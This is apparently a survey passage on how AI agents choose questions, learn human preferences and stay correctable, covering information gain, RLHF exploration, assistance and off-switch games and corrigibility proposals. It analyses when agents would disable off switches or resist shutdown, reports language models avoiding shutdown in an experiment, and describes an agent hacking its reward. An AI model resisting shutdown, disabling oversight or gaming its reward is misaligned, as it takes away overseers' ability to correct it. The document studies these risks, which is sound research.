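Information gain counts every bit of uncertainty equally, whether or not it matters to a decision. The assistant with the disk-space task could ask whether the person likes red or blue folder labels. If both are equally likely, the answer yields 1 bit. Asking whether the folder is junk yields only 0.72 bits when the probability of junk is 0.8, since

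−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72.

An assistant that maximises information gain would therefore ask about the colour. The value of information, by contrast, measures only how much an answer would improve the decision. The colour doesn't affect whether to delete the folder, so learning it has no value by this measure.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Value before the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
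| Red or blue labels, equally likely? | 1 | 0 |
| Is the folder junk? (*p* = 0.5) | 1 | 5 |
| Is the folder junk? (*p* = 0.8) | 0.72 | 8 |
| Is the folder junk? (*p* = 10/11) | 0.44 | 9.1 |

Over the last three rows, the two measures move in opposite directions. As junk becomes more likely, the assistant has less left to learn, but the answer becomes more useful because the assistant is closer to deleting the folder.

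*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes information gain as the state-of-the-art way to choose queries, but points out that reducing entropy may be the wrong aim if the agent's real goal is something else. Information gain is popular partly because a question's value is so hard to compute. To compute it, an agent has to work out its best policy after every possible answer, and for a robot each of those policies may take hours of training.

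Information gain also has an advantage when the agent doesn't know its later tasks. Asking about the label colour doesn't help it free disk space, but the answer would be useful if the next task were to reorganise the desktop.

### Asking only about what separates the best plans

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) found a compromise in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent still measures information, but only about which plan is better. They illustrate this with a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has time for one of two promising routes. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice depends only on the apple and the corn, and the robot needs to ask two questions instead of four.

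The method repeats three steps:

1. Draw several reward functions at random according to the agent's beliefs, and find a good policy for each.
2. Among these, pick the two policies, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer should give the most information about that difference.

Writing *G* for total reward and *I* for information gain, the last step chooses

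*q*\* = argmax<sub>*q*</sub> *I*(*G*(π₁) − *G*(π₂); answer to *q*).

This is optimistic because a policy is worth investigating if any plausible reward makes it the best. For the folder, the two policies are deleting it and leaving it alone. The label colour doesn't affect the difference between them, so asking about it scores 0.

The score still measures uncertainty rather than the value of information. The agent would investigate a difference of 50 ± 10 before one of 0 ± 5 because the first is more uncertain, even though only investigating the second is likely to change its choice. The method relies on step 1 to leave out policies that are almost certainly worse. It also never weighs a question's benefit against the drawbacks of asking.

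In one experiment, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. Each robot could ask for 20 ratings of short clips, which a program supplied. The table gives the regret of the resulting policies.

| How the agent chose questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Lindner and colleagues' method | 2.4 | 2.2 |

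Choosing questions to maximise information about the whole reward did no better than choosing them at random, because both approaches asked about parts of the corridor that didn't matter to the policy. The better policies did not always come with a more accurate overall model of the reward. The advantage was less consistent in a larger test on eight standard movement tasks, where the method was better on average but random questions beat it on a few tasks.

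The method saves human time but requires a lot of computing. The corridor experiments took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. Lindner and colleagues also assume that the agent can interact freely with its environment and needs to limit only its questions. That assumption suits a simulator, but a cautious agent in the real world has to limit its interactions too. The method aims for a good policy in one environment, so a reward model trained this way may transfer poorly to others.

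### Asking about behaviour that never happens

To ask whether a behaviour is dangerous, an agent has to show it to someone, and it should not have to carry it out first. ReQueST, the method from *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, solves this by imagining behaviour in a learned model of the world. It generates four types of example for a person to label:

- behaviour about which several reward models disagree;
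- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, to catch cases where the reward model is wrongly enthusiastic;
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger;
- behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

These are stand-ins for the value of information, which is intractable for realistic problems, according to the paper. The high-reward examples are especially useful because they show which plans the agent rates highest before it acts on them. In a navigation task, an early reward model wrongly predicted that the area beyond the goal was better than the goal. ReQueST generated an example from that area, and a label of "neutral" corrected the error.

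In the same task, the agent started near the goal in training but near a trap in deployment. ReQueST learned to identify every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that could ask only about behaviour they had tried never learned of the trap, and 75% of their deployments failed. However, a program simulated the user, and the researchers hand-coded the model of how the agent moves. The result shows that hypothetical questions help when the agent's model of the world is accurate, but an accurate model is hard to get in practice. When training and deployment conditions were the same, ReQueST did no better than the ordinary methods at navigation or at recognising handwritten digits, though it did beat them in a car-racing game.

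*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* tested the approach with real people and a model learned from video. The agent had to collect three apples in an arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena carefully to supply data for the model. They then spent 10 hours watching clips generated by the model and drawing a curve of how good each moment was.

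The resulting agent ate two apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but even in its best run it fell off more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes by the contractors. In another version of the arena, the agent could corrupt its reward signal by bumping into certain blocks. Only ReQueST's agent learned the task there, while the standard agent learned to push the blocks apart for a permanently high reward and largely ignored the apples.

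The learned model limits what the agent can ask. People may not understand unrealistic examples, as happened with images from the car-racing game, but an agent that asks only about realistic ones may miss the unusual cases that most need a label. ReQueST has a setting for this trade-off, and the best value differed between tasks.

The model also needs data from situations that are close to unsafe. Removing every unsafe event from the contractors' data made little difference in the arena, probably because people could walk close to the edge without falling. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor has no such intermediate cases, since the cup is either safe in its grip or about to break. The paper suggests practising with plastic cups, in the hope that the model generalises to porcelain ones.

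### Pessimism and optimism in preference training

Developers of language models learn what people want on a much larger scale, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

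As elsewhere in reinforcement learning, pessimism suits fixed data and optimism suits training that collects new comparisons. Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 1.0 ± 0.1 and response B has 0.9 ± 0.5. A pessimist compares the low ends of the two ranges, 0.9 and 0.4, and chooses A, while an optimist compares the high ends, 1.1 and 1.4, and chooses B. B is the better choice only if people will compare new responses, because their answers can reveal an overestimate.

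*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) handles both cases by changing one sign. It fits a reward function *r* to the comparisons by maximising

log-likelihood(*r*) + α·*V*(*r*) when new data will come in, and

log-likelihood(*r*) − α·*V*(*r*) when the data are fixed.

*V*(*r*) is the value that the best policy could reach if *r* were the true reward, and α sets the strength of the bias. If two reward functions explain the comparisons equally well, the optimistic version favors the one with the higher *V*(*r*), and the pessimistic version favors the one with the lower. The bias removes the need to estimate the uncertainty of each response separately, which is difficult for a large neural network.

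Most training that collects new comparisons relies on the language model's randomness for variety. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), such passive sampling may never produce the best response if the model gives it a low probability. For example, a response with a probability of one in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 samples. The number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially as the penalty for drifting gets weaker. If it grows as *e*<sup>1/β</sup>, where β is now the strength of that penalty, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the number from about 22,000 to 485 million.

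Recent theory therefore focuses on optimistic sampling. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) develops exploration schemes with provable guarantees, on the grounds that a fixed dataset cannot adapt to the range of possible text and so wastes expensive human judgements. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends optimistic algorithms from the usual drift penalty to a wider family of penalties. In each round of its algorithm, the current model and the previous one each write a response, and a person picks the better one. The algorithm refits the reward model *r* to all the comparisons so far, adds a bonus *b* for uncertainty, and trains the next model on the optimistic estimate *r* + *b*.

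An optimism bonus is fairly safe here because each response serves as a question that only a paid rater reads, so a poor one does little harm. The same bonus would be riskier in an agent that can run commands, because trying an uncertain response could mean deleting a folder.

### Inferring goals from a conversation

Preference training teaches a model what people tend to want, but an assistant also has to find out what this person wants today. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to ask such questions on behalf of a larger agent. Its reward for a question *Q* with answer *A* is

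*R* = (1/*L*) · [log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*)],

where *G* is a written statement of the user's true goal, *L* is its length and *x* is the conversation so far. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal more probable, and asking nothing earns 0. A pointless question can earn less than 0, because it adds distracting text.

On the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, this raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model several times larger asked 2.6 per task and slightly lowered the success rate. When the researchers made the model ask more often, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell.

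The improvement is modest: two or three extra tasks out of 50 in the airline test and fewer than two out of 115 in the retail test. There was little room for more, at least for the weaker agents. One of them succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions, 17.8% with the trained questioner and only 18% when it had the full goal from the start, so most of its failures had other causes. Deng and colleagues also needed the true goal in writing to compute the reward. And they needed a simulated user who revealed details only in reply to specific questions, because with a more forthcoming user the model could have earned its reward by asking something generic.

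Real users may not start with a complete goal. Someone who asks for cake ingredients may decide only later that the cake should be vanilla, serve 12 and contain no dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, 2025) presents a method called GOOD for such conversations. GOOD replaces the fixed list of reward functions with a changing list of goals in plain language.

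After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals and removes those that no longer fit. It then compares the remaining sets in pairs to judge which is more likely given the conversation. The program tallies the wins and losses. Goals with a high and stable share of wins go to the part of the agent that acts. This part also receives the less certain goals, so it can ask about them. A person can read the whole list, unlike the weights of a neural network.

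*Humility by Design*, a profile by the work's funder, Schmidt Sciences, describes an agent that acts only once its uncertainty has fallen. But in the published method, GOOD, a language model is given both lists and chooses whether to act or keep talking, and no rule stops it from acting too early. GOOD also doesn't calculate how useful a question would be.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding. In each domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that worked from the full conversation or a summary of it, though it used somewhat more computation. Language models played the users and scored the results. In a small check, human ratings agreed closely with the automatic ones for groceries and somewhat less closely for the robot. GOOD's large lead in interpretability means little, because the scoring penalised any agent that did not display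 its goals.

A separate test of the ranking step used 30 multiple-choice questions, with the possible answers standing in for goals. When the list included the right answer, comparing pairs found it every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely answer succeeded 59% to 63% of the time. When a model had to write the list itself, comparing pairs succeeded only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods. Better ranking can't make up for a goal that is missing from the list. If the assistant never lists keeping old records as a possible goal, it has no reason to ask whether the folder contains any.

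## Does uncertainty about human wishes make an agent accept correction?

Someone who forgot to mention the old records may still object when the assistant starts to delete them. The objection helps only if the assistant is corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, change and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't finish its task if it's switched off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and colleagues have proposed that an agent unsure of what people want would lose that reason.

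### The assistance game

The proposal uses the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines as a game between a human H and a robot R with identical payoffs. It has these parts:

- a set of world states *s*, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible objectives, one of which, θ, is the human's true objective;
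- a shared reward *R*(*s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>; θ);
- starting probabilities for the state and for θ, and a discount factor γ.

Only the human knows θ. Both players try to maximise the same quantity:

*J* = E[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> γ<sup>*t*</sup> *R*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*<sup>H</sup>, *a<sub>t</sub>*<sup>R</sup>; θ)].

The robot gets no separate reward for asking or obeying. But the human's actions depend on θ, so they are evidence about it. The robot may raise *J* by asking a question, waiting to see what the human does, or leaving a decision to the human. It does so only when it expects the result to be better for the human than acting at once.

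### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) applies this idea to a single decision. An agent has a plan but doesn't know its value to a person. It can carry out the plan at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. A person who always judges correctly will allow the plan only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent therefore gains 4 by leaving its switch alone, which is the value of the information in the person's decision.

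Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

The result depends on the person's choice being related to the plan's value. If lightning switched the agent off half the time regardless of the plan, waiting would be worth only 1, and the agent would do better to protect itself.

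People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε.

This falls below 2 when ε passes 0.4. More generally, if the agent believes the plan is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least a half, it should wait only while ε is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer its passenger an off switch.

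The model of human error is optimistic because it makes mistakes rarer as the stakes rise. The person allows a plan of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*U*/β</sup>), where β measures how erratic the person is. Someone who misjudges 1% of plans worth ±10 would misjudge 39% of plans worth ±1. If people really do judge important plans better, the agent's deference would be most secure when the stakes are highest.

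Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that an agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence, so designers who make it less certain than that to gain deference also make it less useful. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that an agent remains under the supervision of an imperfect person only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about that person's utility. A program that produces a single best estimate in effect sets *p* to 0 or 1, so any human error is a reason not to wait.

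### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a person wants help deleting some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion script was written for 1.0 or 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the script is worth 0.

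| | Old script | New script |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing which script the assistant has. The script is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the person stops it there, but allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth +2 on average. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs old scripts at once and waits only with new ones. When the assistant waits, the person can then infer that the script is new, so a person on version 1.0 knows to stop it. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The person benefits from this policy even though they are perfectly rational and the assistant bypasses them half the time.

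One remedy is to let the assistant describe the script. If it can report everything it has seen, always waiting is optimal again, and here the payoff rises to 2. But Garber and colleagues construct games in which a smaller increase in communication, just one more possible message, changes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting. The extra message makes a better joint plan possible, and that plan requires the assistant to act alone most of the time.

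Telling the person more can also make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, showing the person the full version number instead of just its first digit raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3. The assistant then stops deferring to the person on one of its two types of script.

Extra communication never lowers the best payoff the two can reach, so the loss of deference does no harm within the model. But the model assumes that the assistant has the right payoffs. If they were wrong, running old scripts immediately would remove the person's chance to notice the error.

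### Fully updated deference

Now suppose the agent in the off-switch game studies the person's past choices until it is 99% sure that its plan is good.

| Confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better while |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10ε | ε < 0.4 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10ε | ε < 0.01 |

At first, waiting for a person who errs one time in twenty was worth 5.5, and acting without waiting was worth 2. Now waiting is worth 9.4 and acting is worth 9.8. Even a person who never errs would add only 0.1, so the agent will go ahead if the delay reduces the value by more than that.

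Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The agent deferred because the person's decision contained information it lacked. Once the agent's curiosity had led it to collect that information by other means, it no longer had that reason to be cautious.

This is harmless if the agent's 99% confidence is accurate, since acting is then better for the person. But an agent that is 99% sure and wrong is dangerous, and people need the switch to work in exactly that case.

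An agent that can foresee that it will learn more may resist even earlier. Suppose its confidence is still 60%, and a person who errs 10% of the time is about to decide whether to switch it off. Waiting for that decision is worth 5. Disabling the switch would be worth 5.9 if the agent could then study the matter and decide with a 1% error rate. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information. They warned that an agent with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

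### Could the agent start with a wider range of possibilities?

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky on this problem. Russell replies that the agent should start with a weak prior, spread over a great many objectives, and narrow it gradually. Meanwhile, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He argues that it could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. If it settled on an objective that was only 0.1% off, he adds, people might still get 99.9% of the possible value.

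Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain. It then pursues the average of the objectives it still considers possible. He believes this average would be far from what people value under any learning rule they now know how to write down.

A prior that never narrows would not preserve deference either. Suppose the agent is 60% confident that a plan is good, and a person who errs 10% of the time says yes to it. The agent's confidence rises to 93%. The 7% chance that the plan is bad is now lower than the person's error rate, so the agent no longer has a reason to wait for that person. If the person then says stop, and the agent treats the two answers as independent, they cancel out and its confidence returns to 60%. Acting is worth 2 at that level, so the agent goes ahead. If the person's answers contained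 no information, the agent would stay uncertain, but it would have no reason to wait for them.

A wide prior can still postpone the problem for a long time. An assistant that is 99% sure about one folder may know little about the next, so it could still have much to learn for as long as it is in use.

The more serious difficulty is that the agent's prior may exclude the truth. Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how a single programming error can cause this. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. One agent in ten has a sign error and believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54 and so always better than 1. Nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice, so it also ignores an order to shut down.

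In the 5% of cases where the agent is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if the human earned the maximum of 2 in every other case, they would lose 0.6 on average by using the agent.

Carey's faulty agent is properly uncertain about θ, but its mistake is about something else. The blog post makes the same point with an agent that is unsure only which colour of paperclip people like best. The agent will ask them, then fill the universe with paperclips of that colour even if they don't want paperclips.

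In Carey's example, hard-coding the agent to obey the shutdown order restores a positive average of 0.9. The fix fails if the agent can avoid the situations in which the order works. Engineers could also make the agent indifferent to shutdown by giving it a reward equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down. It then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the button if doing so would increase its reward even trivially. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small, verified part of the program working correctly rather than on the whole prior and reward function being right.

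### Could changing preferences keep the agent uncertain?

People change their minds, and an agent that expects this will become less sure of their wishes over time. Suppose the person's wish about the plan has a 5% chance of reversing each day. An agent that was 99% sure would be about 94% sure after one day, 90% after two and 67% after ten. By the second day, it would again wait for a person who errs 10% of the time. These changes renew the agent's uncertainty, just as wear on a machine renews a controller's uncertainty about the gain.

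This is a good reason for an agent to check before it acts on an old instruction. But it gives no protection just after the agent has learned something, and it requires designers to set a drift rate, which they could get wrong. If the agent believed the daily chance of a reversal was 0.05%, it would take about 200 days to become as uncertain as it did in two days. An agent that models changing wishes may also find reasons to influence them.

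Some changes may not fit the agent's list of objectives. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that any formal account of human values fails once the process it governs stops revising it, and applies this criticism to assistance games. For example, an assistant might learn that consent means explicit approval, then become so familiar that users approve things they would otherwise have refused. An agent that only tracks movement between existing hypotheses can't represent the new question of whether this still counts as consent. Spizzirri proposes instead an agent whose values keep developing through its interactions with people, though whether anyone can build one is still unknown.

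### Making deference a priority in itself

Designers could instead make the agent defer to humans whether or not it is uncertain. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five separate utilities: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. They are ranked lexicographically, so a lower priority can never outweigh a higher one.

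In practice, each utility gets a weight, and the agent's deference depends on the gaps between the weights. For a task worth between −10 and +10, the weights 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions if irreversible acts always incur the full penalty. Waiting then scores +43 and acting without permission scores −43, a difference of 86. The most the agent could gain elsewhere by not waiting is 85: 44 from truthfulness, 21 from avoiding irreversible effects and 20 from the task. The agent therefore waits whether it is 60% or 100% sure of its plan, and learning does not make it less deferential.

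The guarantee weakens when the agent has to learn these utilities from data. Suppose its estimate of the total is off by at most 0.01 and its planning falls short of the optimum by at most 0.01. With the weights above, Nayebi's limit on the probability of failure in a single step is about 12%. Reducing the task's weight from 1 to 0.1 lowers the limit to below 1% for the same errors.

An agent like this asks even when the answer is worth nothing, and obeys people with bad judgement. If the person in the off-switch game were wrong 70% of the time, waiting would be worth −1, but the agent would still wait. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. The proof guarantees a benefit only if the human reliably stops the agent whenever its plan is expected to do harm.

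Benavoli and colleagues also give shutdown absolute priority, but only when the person asks for it. The agent's preference depends on the instruction, since a person is taken to prefer shutdown if they say "shut down" and the task otherwise. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, draws a similar distinction using the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Benavoli and colleagues warn that this dependence on instructions is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

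Stating the priority in words has had mixed results. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced that rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction overrode all others reduced its rate to 2%. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models always complied once the instructions explained how to shut down, so some of the apparent resistance was probably confusion about what the experimenters wanted.

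### Having no preference about shutdown

Thorstad sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents with a shutdown button. It says that an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. The theorem rests on several assumptions about rational choice, and on the assumption that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

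Thornley's solution is to give the agent incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. Suppose an agent could write one or three reports before a shutdown today, or five or ten before a shutdown tomorrow. It prefers writing three reports to writing one, and ten to five. But it has no preference between any outcome with a shutdown today and any outcome with a shutdown tomorrow, so it has no reason to spend effort changing when it is shut down.

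Thornley's preferences are more robust than indifference. A small bonus is enough to sway an indifferent agent, which is how the compensated agent in Carey's example came to avoid its button. Adding an eleventh report to tomorrow's total does not sway an agent with Thornley's preferences, because the agent still can't rank tomorrow's results against today's.

These preferences don't depend on uncertainty, so the agent keeps them when it learns what people want. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an agent with a settled goal, even a benevolent one, gains from weakening people's power to override it. Clark acknowledges that the argument does not apply to agents with incomplete preferences like Thornley's.

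It also does not apply to an agent that expects to make mistakes in pursuing its goal. An agent could know exactly what people want and still value someone who can catch its errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly point out that a person may know a crucial fact about the world that the agent lacks. Other kinds of uncertainty besides uncertainty about human wishes therefore support deference, though an agent can reduce these by learning too.

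Thornley's approach may make an agent less useful, because an agent with no preference about when it shuts down may also see no reason to keep its battery from running out. Thorstad argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by reducing performance, and that the evidence for a catastrophic version of the problem is not yet strong enough to justify that loss.

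### Assistance games in practice

Most assistance games are too hard to solve exactly, because the agent has to account for how every action might change its beliefs. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game. In the long run, they achieve at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the reward that the best pair of policies would achieve. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

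Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built the first assistant of this kind for a large problem. It helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each incorrect block.

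Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing, much like a controller that turns itself off. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. Separate parts of its neural network predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses both predictions to plan.

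Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person to train the assistant. They recorded five people over 18 building sessions, trained a model to imitate them, and combined the model with planning. The table shows how this simulated person did alone and with each of two assistants, on houses the assistants had not seen.

| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
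|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They were impressed by how well AssistanceZero took correction. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

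This shows that an agent can learn to accept correction from uncertainty alone, at least in a favourable setting. The training and test houses came from the same collection, so the assistant's prior was about right, and anyone could undo a mistake by breaking a block. The assistant had no off switch to protect and no way to ask a question in words. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding a PPO assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

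In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a much smaller building task in which an uncertain robot can still be impossible to correct. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

An ordinary robot assumes that the person is simply choosing a block that fits the goal. A block at the side is the only correct move for the wide shape but one of two correct moves for the tall shape. Seeing a block at the side therefore raises the robot's probability for the wide shape from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). If *b* is 0.2, the probability rises only to 0.33, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had put a block on top, the robot would have put one at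 the side, which also completes the tall shape. Whenever *b* is below 1/3, a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot also considers how the person expects to be understood. Someone who wanted the tall shape would put a block on top, since no robot could misread that. A block at the side must mean the wide shape, so the robot builds toward that shape even if it initially gave it a probability of 0.01. The method finds an optimal strategy in a single round of this reasoning, provided that each goal has its own signal and that giving the signal doesn't hinder the person's progress. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked the method by calculation for this two-shape task, not with human participants.

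Their robot is corrigible in the sense that the person can steer it to any goal on its list. But in the idealised case of a perfectly rational person, it becomes certain of the goal after one move. If the person had put that block in the wrong place by accident, no later move could correct the robot's belief. A robot working with real people would have to allow for mistakes, and so remain a little unsure of what each move means.

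## When is it coherent to be pessimistic about acts and optimistic about information?

In the off-switch game, an uncertain agent never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide, because it learns from the decision and the delay itself does no harm. A general theorem extends this reasoning to free evidence of any kind, but it assumes that the agent assigns one probability to each possibility and maximises expected value. An agent that judges acts by the worst of several plausible hypotheses does neither. It may refuse to ask anything, give up value to stay ignorant, or give up too much for an answer.

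### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), he was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar proof in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

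Suppose an agent can choose an act *a* now, or first observe an answer *y* for free. Good's theorem is that

Σ<sub>*y*</sub> P(*y*) · max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*U*(*a*) | *y*] ≥ max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*y*</sub> P(*y*) · E[*U*(*a*) | *y*].

The left side is the expected utility of learning and then choosing. The right side is the expected utility of choosing now.

To prove the inequality, let *a*\* be the best act without the evidence. After any answer, *a*\* is still available, so the best act is at least as good as *a*\*. Averaging over the answers completes the proof. Learning is strictly better unless *a*\* is still among the best acts after every possible answer. In the folder example, *a*\* is to leave the folder alone, and the gain from a free answer is the 8 calculated earlier.

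In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. Observing must not change the state of the world. Skyrms's counterexample is a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it's dry. Probes often break this assumption. The evidence must also not change the value of any outcome, so learning who the murderer is doesn't count as free evidence for someone deciding whether to read the novel.

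The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in the brain to make them believe the opposite of whatever an experiment reveals, so the prisoner has no reason to want the result. Neth (2025) raises a similar doubt about the off-switch game in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, arguing that AI agents might not defer to people, because they might not value learning or might not be certain to learn what people prefer.

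Even an agent that follows the usual updating rule can do worse by looking. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye describes an unmarked clock whose single hand points to one of four positions. A glance from a distance narrows the possibilities to the hand's true position and the two beside it. The agent may bet on "odd" or "even", winning 0.4 if right and losing 0.6 if wrong. Before looking, it gives each position the same probability, so it declines both bets.

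If the hand is at 1, a glance leaves open positions 4, 1 and 2. Two of those are even, so the agent bets on "even" and loses. It loses in the same way wherever the hand is. The example assumes that the agent can't tell exactly which three positions remain. If it could, it would know that the hand was at the middle one.

The choice of decision theory also matters. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it indicates about the world, including things the act doesn't cause. Suppose a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. The predictor now offers a free look inside, and its predictions are just as accurate for people who accept. An evidential agent knows that after looking it would take both the box and the $1,000, whatever it saw, and that this would indicate an empty box.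 Skyrms concludes that the agent would presumably refuse to look.

### Pessimism about the question itself

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, all compatible with the evidence, that an agent uses instead of a single distribution. Suppose the assistant knows only that the probability of junk, *p*, lies between 0.5 and 0.99. Deleting is worth 110*p* − 100 and asking is worth 10*p* − 1, as before. A pessimist compares the lowest value each action can have in that range.

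| Choice | Lowest expected value, *p* from 0.5 to 0.99 | Worst single outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | −45 | −100 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 4 | −1 |

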